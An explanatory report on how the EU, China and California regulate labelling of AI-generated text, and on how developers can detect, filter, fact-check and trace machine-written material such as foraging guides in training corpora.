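The EU's AI Act places separate duties on companies that provide AI systems and on people who use them to publish. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated text in a form that machines can detect. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), an amending law gave systems already on the market until 2 December, a deadline that has just passed.

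The Act leaves the choice of method open. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a voluntary code with practical steps, and about 190 organisations had signed it by August. If someone in the EU writes a foraging guide with ChatGPT or Claude, the Act requires the company behind the chatbot to mark the text, but buyers of the book cannot see the mark.

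Publishers have a narrower duty to tell readers that a machine generated a text. It applies to anyone who uses AI professionally to produce text that informs the public on "matters of public interest". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises in *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* that the list of such matters is specific, but that publications touching on consumer safety or public health deserve a closer look. A guide to edible mushrooms seems to fit both categories, though a publisher could argue that it is a hobby book.

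Even if the duty applies, it has a large exception. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice'* (2026) notes that the rule concerns text that has had no human review or editorial control. For the exception to apply, the Act also requires a person or company to hold editorial responsibility for the publication. This makes sense for a newspaper with editors who can check a story. But the reviewer of a self-published mushroom guide may be the same person who typed the prompt, and Article 50 does not require that person to have any knowledge of mushrooms.

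An invented author cannot hold editorial responsibility, so "Edwin J. Smith" would not satisfy the exception. The real person behind the name might satisfy it if they had read the text and accepted responsibility for it. The think tank CEPA describes the exception as requiring "genuine" review, which should exclude someone who only glanced at the pages. An authority would have to find the publisher to learn what kind of review took place.

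The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. FEDIL adds that publishers need not label text generated and published before the rules began. Guides already on sale can therefore stay on sale without a label. The duty to disclose falls on the publisher, not the shop. Amazon has its own rule on declaring AI text, but shoppers do not see the declarations.

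China's rules come closer to covering such a book. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. A national standard specifies where each label goes and what information it contains, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025). Users who post generated content online must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn readers. A service may supply text without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling.

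A machine-written guide sold as an e-book on a Chinese platform would therefore probably need a label, even if someone had reviewed it. It is less clear whether a paperback would, because the measures govern online services. Even a clear label has limited value if readers trust the machine. The family in China who ate mushrooms containing amatoxins, for example, knew they had asked an AI tool.

The United States has no federal requirement to watermark generated content. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer detection tools and embed information about origin in generated images, video and audio. The law does not cover text, as CEPA points out, so it does not apply to the words of a machine-written foraging guide. If the same book included a generated photograph of a death cap, the company whose model made it might have to embed a disclosure in the image. Printing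 the book removes that embedded data, and the law does not require a notice on the page.

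## Filtering and tracing what goes into training corpora

Labels and watermarks can't help developers identify machine-written books they have already copied without them. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such books they have copied. No public record shows a machine-written foraging guide, herbal or health handbook in a named training corpus, though court records show how one could get there.

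### How books get in

Web crawls supply much of the text in training corpora. Meta took about two-thirds of the training data for its Llama 1 and Llama 2 models from Common Crawl, according to the ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). A crawler seldom finds the full text of a book on sale, but it can save a free preview, a sales page or a website that has copied a chapter.

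Developers also wanted whole books, which are long, consistent and mostly well written. Both companies in the table below downloaded books from shadow libraries, websites that offer free copies regardless of copyright. Anthropic later also bought printed books. The dates for Anthropic come from the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

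| Company | Collection | Date obtained | Number of books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Books3 | Early 2021 | 196,640 |
| Anthropic | Library Genesis | June 2021 | At least 5 million copies |
| Anthropic | Pirate Library Mirror | July 2022 | At least 2 million copies |
| Meta | Library Genesis | October 2022 | Not stated |
| Meta | Anna's Archive | Early 2024 | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Printed books, bought and scanned | From 2024 | Millions |

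The first four collections predate ChatGPT, so they can contain hardly any machine-written guidebooks. Anna's Archive could have held some by early 2024. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Libraries Are Forbidden Fruit for AI Companies. But at What Cost?* quotes a DeepSeek paper that describes cleaning 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from that archive.

Anthropic's printed books were often second-hand, so many must be older than ChatGPT. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Engineers then chose parts of the collection for training by language, subject and whether the author was famous. They valued well-organised facts and "good writing", so they might have excluded a crude herbal but not a fluent one.

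The judge complained that Anthropic had resisted disclosing on the record which copies it used for training. The company had handed over a spreadsheet showing what went into several models, then withdrew it. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a Washington Post report that Anthropic said it had not trained its commercially released models on the copies covered by its later settlement. According to the order, parts of the pirated collections were used to train some models, but Anthropic may not have released those models.

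AI companies still want books, and Fortune (2026) reports that they increasingly look beyond the open internet for good writing. According to figures in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, self-published titles made up about 84% of the 4.17 million books registered with an ISBN in the United States in 2025, so a company that bought one copy of every new title would get mostly self-published books. Some machine-written handbooks are probably already in recent corpora, but this is an inference from how developers collect books.

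### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of readable pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

The researchers ran one detector on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, the earliest from 2019, and a second detector on the English pages. They treated flags on pages from before 2022 as false positives, then used the false-positive rates, along with tests on known machine-written text, to correct the counts for later pages.

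| Type of page, August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English pages collected in July 2026 and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release.

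Both groups used the Open Pangram detector, but apparently with different settings. Bestvater and colleagues' version flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5% of older English-only pages. A stricter setting misses more AI text, and Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for this. But their detector would have to miss roughly 70% of the AI text to account for the whole gap between the two groups' estimates. The true share for English pages could plausibly be anywhere between a tenth and a third.

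Neither figure covers books for sale. Pew Research Center, which published the lower estimate, notes that Common Crawl probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins. The share in a training corpus will also differ from the share on the web, because developers remove duplicates and filter the rest.

### Old text and trusted sources

The surest way to exclude chatbot text is to use only material collected before late 2022. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2021, for example, cannot contain anything written by ChatGPT. The collection date matters more than the date printed on a page, because a publisher can falsify the printed date.

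A model trained only on such text would have no information about newer drugs or recent safety warnings, and it would become more outdated every year. It would also miss corrections. For example, the cutoff would keep the 1959 article and the early Iranian papers that contain "vegetative electron microscopy", but exclude nearly all the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense.

Library collections offer older text. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, released the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, totaling 242 billion tokens. About 60% of the collection it came from dates from 1820 to 1920. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, mention two language models that other developers trained with the help of these books, one only on text from before 1913 and the other only on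 text from before 1931. Developers can therefore train a language model without any machine-written text.

Such a model could still give dangerous advice. People in central and eastern Europe long ate the brown roll-rim, *Paxillus involutus*, before doctors recognised that eating it repeatedly can cause a fatal immune reaction. An author in 1900 could have called it edible in good faith. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn users about racist and other harmful language in the old books, and the medical advice in those books needs the same caution.

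Scanning errors remain too. Lowry-Duda and colleagues removed page numbers and repeated headings, but they did not rescan the books or try to correct individual misread words. If the original scan joined two columns, the merged sentences are probably still there. They preferred to label most features of the text, such as its language and duplicate paragraphs, so that each developer could decide what to leave out. Keeping only English, as many developers do, would discard half the collection.

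Another approach is to accept text only from a list of trusted sites. Government and university sites have about a fifth as much AI text as .com sites, but a strict list would exclude most small sites. The least central 90% of domains hold about two-fifths of the pages that Visokay and colleagues considered, and include personal sites and local organisations. A mushroom club's page about a dangerous local lookalike may well be on one of these domains. A trusted publisher can also make mistakes, as Springer Nature's journal *Cureus* did when it described bixonimania as a real disease.

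### Filters that judge the writing

Quality classifiers score each document, usually after learning from examples that the developers consider good or bad. Some developers have a language model grade the documents. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a paper on errors in automated research, cites evidence that models used as judges favour fluent, confident text. Machine-written handbooks are usually both, so a quality filter could even increase their share of a corpus. Harmful training data can also pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave.

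AI-text detectors aim more directly at machine-written text. Suppose a corpus contains a million documents, 300,000 of them machine-written. A detector that catches 90% of these, with a false positive rate of 1%, removes 270,000 machine-written documents and 7,000 human ones. The machine-written share of what remains is

30,000 ÷ (30,000 + 693,000) ≈ 4.1%

The error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured give less encouraging results for the same million documents.

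| Detector and type of text | AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged | Human documents lost | AI share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 7,000 | 4% |
| Open Pangram, English only | 72.5% | 4.5% | 31,500 | 11% |
| Open Pangram, English and another language | 72.5% | 28.5% | 199,500 | 14% |
| Pangram 4, no English | 71% | 0.01% | 70 | 11% |

The third row assumes that the detector catches as much AI text on bilingual pages as on English ones. The false positive rate for Pangram 4, a commercial detector, comes from 20,100 old pages in all languages, of which the detector flagged 2. It would rarely mistake human writing for AI text, but its developer charges by the word, so filtering a corpus of trillions of words would be expensive.

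Visokay and colleagues set the detector Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections. It wrongly flagged a much larger share of real web pages from before 2022, especially bilingual ones. A community that publishes in its own language and in English could lose more than a quarter of its pages from a corpus filtered this way. The false positives also clustered by website, possibly because the detector reacted to page templates, so filtering could remove almost all of some sites.

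Even a very good detector is an inefficient way to remove dangerous errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the machine-written documents and 1% of the human ones contain such an error. The detector in the first row would remove 5,400 faulty machine-written documents along with 264,600 sound ones, and leave 6,930 faulty human documents in the corpus. Losing so much accurate text may be acceptable to a developer who mainly wants to keep the corpus varied and avoid model collapse, but a developer concerned about wrong doses needs to check the doses themselves.

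### Checking the claim instead of the author

Alber and colleagues' knowledge-graph check tests medical claims regardless of who wrote them. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to measurements from scientific papers. To build a database of how strongly a voltage changes the way different crystals bend light, they used GPT-4o to extract the numbers and a series of checks to decide which ones to accept.

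Some checks required each value to appear verbatim in its source paper and to be that paper's own result. They stopped 86 values at least partly because these were quoted from earlier work or included for comparison. If the database had counted them as new measurements, one result could have looked like several independent ones, as in circular citation.

Other checks used physical laws. The symmetry of a crystal forces some of its coefficients to be zero, and equations link others. When the researchers corrupted ten values in reliable reference data, one at a time, the equations exposed eight of the errors. Such checks work even when only one paper reports a value. A canning guide that claimed an open pan of boiling water reaches 116°C would fail a similar check. But simple physical limits can't show whether a root is poisonous or how much of it a child can safely take.

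For such facts, the main check is agreement between sources. Manoj and colleagues compare each value with the median, the middle value when all are put in order. In simplified form, the score is

score = 0.6745 × (log of value − median log) ÷ typical distance from the median log

The typical distance from the median is also a median, so a few extreme values barely affect it. Software flags scores above 3.5 or below −3.5. If five herbals give doses of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 50 mg, the 50 mg dose scores about 30. It is also ten times the median, which suggests a misplaced decimal point.

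If three of the five had copied the 50 mg dose from one another, the median would be 50, and the check would flag the correct doses. Software therefore has to trace citations before it counts sources. With only one or two sources, which may be all there are for a rare plant, the check cannot show which dose is wrong.

In the latest run, these checks stopped 402 of 816 extracted values. Not all of these were errors, as many concerned properties outside the database's subject. The researchers then compared 112 of the accepted values, all from three papers, with a hand-checked reference and found 30 defective. Further simple checks caught 21 of the 30 but also flagged five correct values. The three papers contained dense tables and one was a scan, so most modern papers would probably produce fewer errors.

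To measure how many errors the checks miss, Manoj and colleagues also generated an artificial dataset and made 15% of the values wrong. Together, the checks found 81% of the errors, and 85% of their flags were correct. They found 78% of the errors copied between reports, but only 55% of the values assigned to the wrong material, since these often looked plausible. In a herbal, the equivalent would be a real dose printed under the name of a similar plant.

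The researchers then trained a small prediction model on the data. The errors made its predictions 32% less accurate, and cleaning the data restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. But when the data contained no errors, the cleaning still flagged 4.5% of the values, and removing them made the model slightly worse. These percentages can't be used to predict how well such checks would work on handbooks, because they depend on how the researchers designed the artificial data, and the model was not a language model.

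With this method, software can hold a doubtful value, along with the reason for doubt, until a person checks it, so nothing is deleted silently. Reviewing the most suspicious 15% of the artificial data would have found 83% of the errors.

Retraction notices provide another check. A developer can compare the papers in a corpus with a list of retractions and remove or label the matches. Chauhan notes that researchers often continue to cite retracted papers, and proposes that AI research tools be tested on whether they recognise them. But a retraction check finds only errors that someone has already reported. It would have missed the *Cureus* article for sixteen months, and most unreliable studies are never retracted. In one attempt to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies, researchers confirmed the findings of only six, or 11%. (Chauhan gives the number as 11, apparently mistaking the percentage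 for the count.)

### Models that find human errors

Language models can also help check texts for errors. In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. Experts reviewed 316 of the suspected mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). The model also proposed a correct fix for about 76% of the mistakes it identified.

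The average number of mistakes the model found per paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Most were minor. Peer reviewers had passed all these papers, so a model's check can add to human review.

A wrong formula often contradicts another line of the same paper, but a wrong dose in a herbal may be consistent with the rest of the book, so the model would need reliable outside sources to find it. If the model relied on its memory and had learned the same wrong dose, it might approve the error.

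### Tracing an answer back to the corpus

When an error gets through, an open corpus makes it possible to look for the source. Ai2, the American research institute that develops the OLMo models, built OLMoTrace for this purpose. A user selects an answer from one of the models, and the tool searches trillions of tokens of training text within seconds:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the corpus.
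2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, judging by their length and how rare their words are.
3. It shows the training documents that contain them.

Searching a training corpus for "vegetative electron microscopy" would lead directly to candidate sources. A short statement of a dose might match thousands of unrelated documents, and a paraphrased error might match none. A match also does not prove that the document caused the model's answer.

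Distinctive phrases are better evidence that a model was trained on a particular text. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* identifies rare phrases that novels share with existing books, counting a phrase as rare only if it appears in at most five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a 4.7-trillion-token snapshot of the internet. If a chatbot with search switched off produced such a phrase from a machine-written herbal, the herbal would be a likely source. An investigator would still need to check the corpus to confirm that the book was in it.

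### What developers must disclose

Two laws require developers to publish some information about their corpora. One of them, the EU's AI Act, requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's 2025 template asks them to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies can list fewer. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

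A list of the largest sources usually leaves out sites with only a few dozen pages. According to Visokay and colleagues, AI text is most common on the least central sites, many of which are that small. The template also does not require companies to list individual books, so a company can describe a collection of scanned books in general terms.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to provide a "high-level summary" of the data they used. They must describe the sources and say whether they bought or licensed any of the data, when they collected it and whether they used synthetic data. Synthetic data here means text that the developer generated for training, so the answer does not show how many machine-written pages came from the web. Large developers have mostly listed broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and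 data from users.

These summaries can show that a developer used Common Crawl or bought books, but not whether the training data included a particular herbal. The companies could disclose this without publishing any copyrighted text. Anthropic, for example, catalogued the printed books it scanned. If developers released the ISBNs of the books they used for training, anyone could check whether *The Natural Healing Handbook* was among them.
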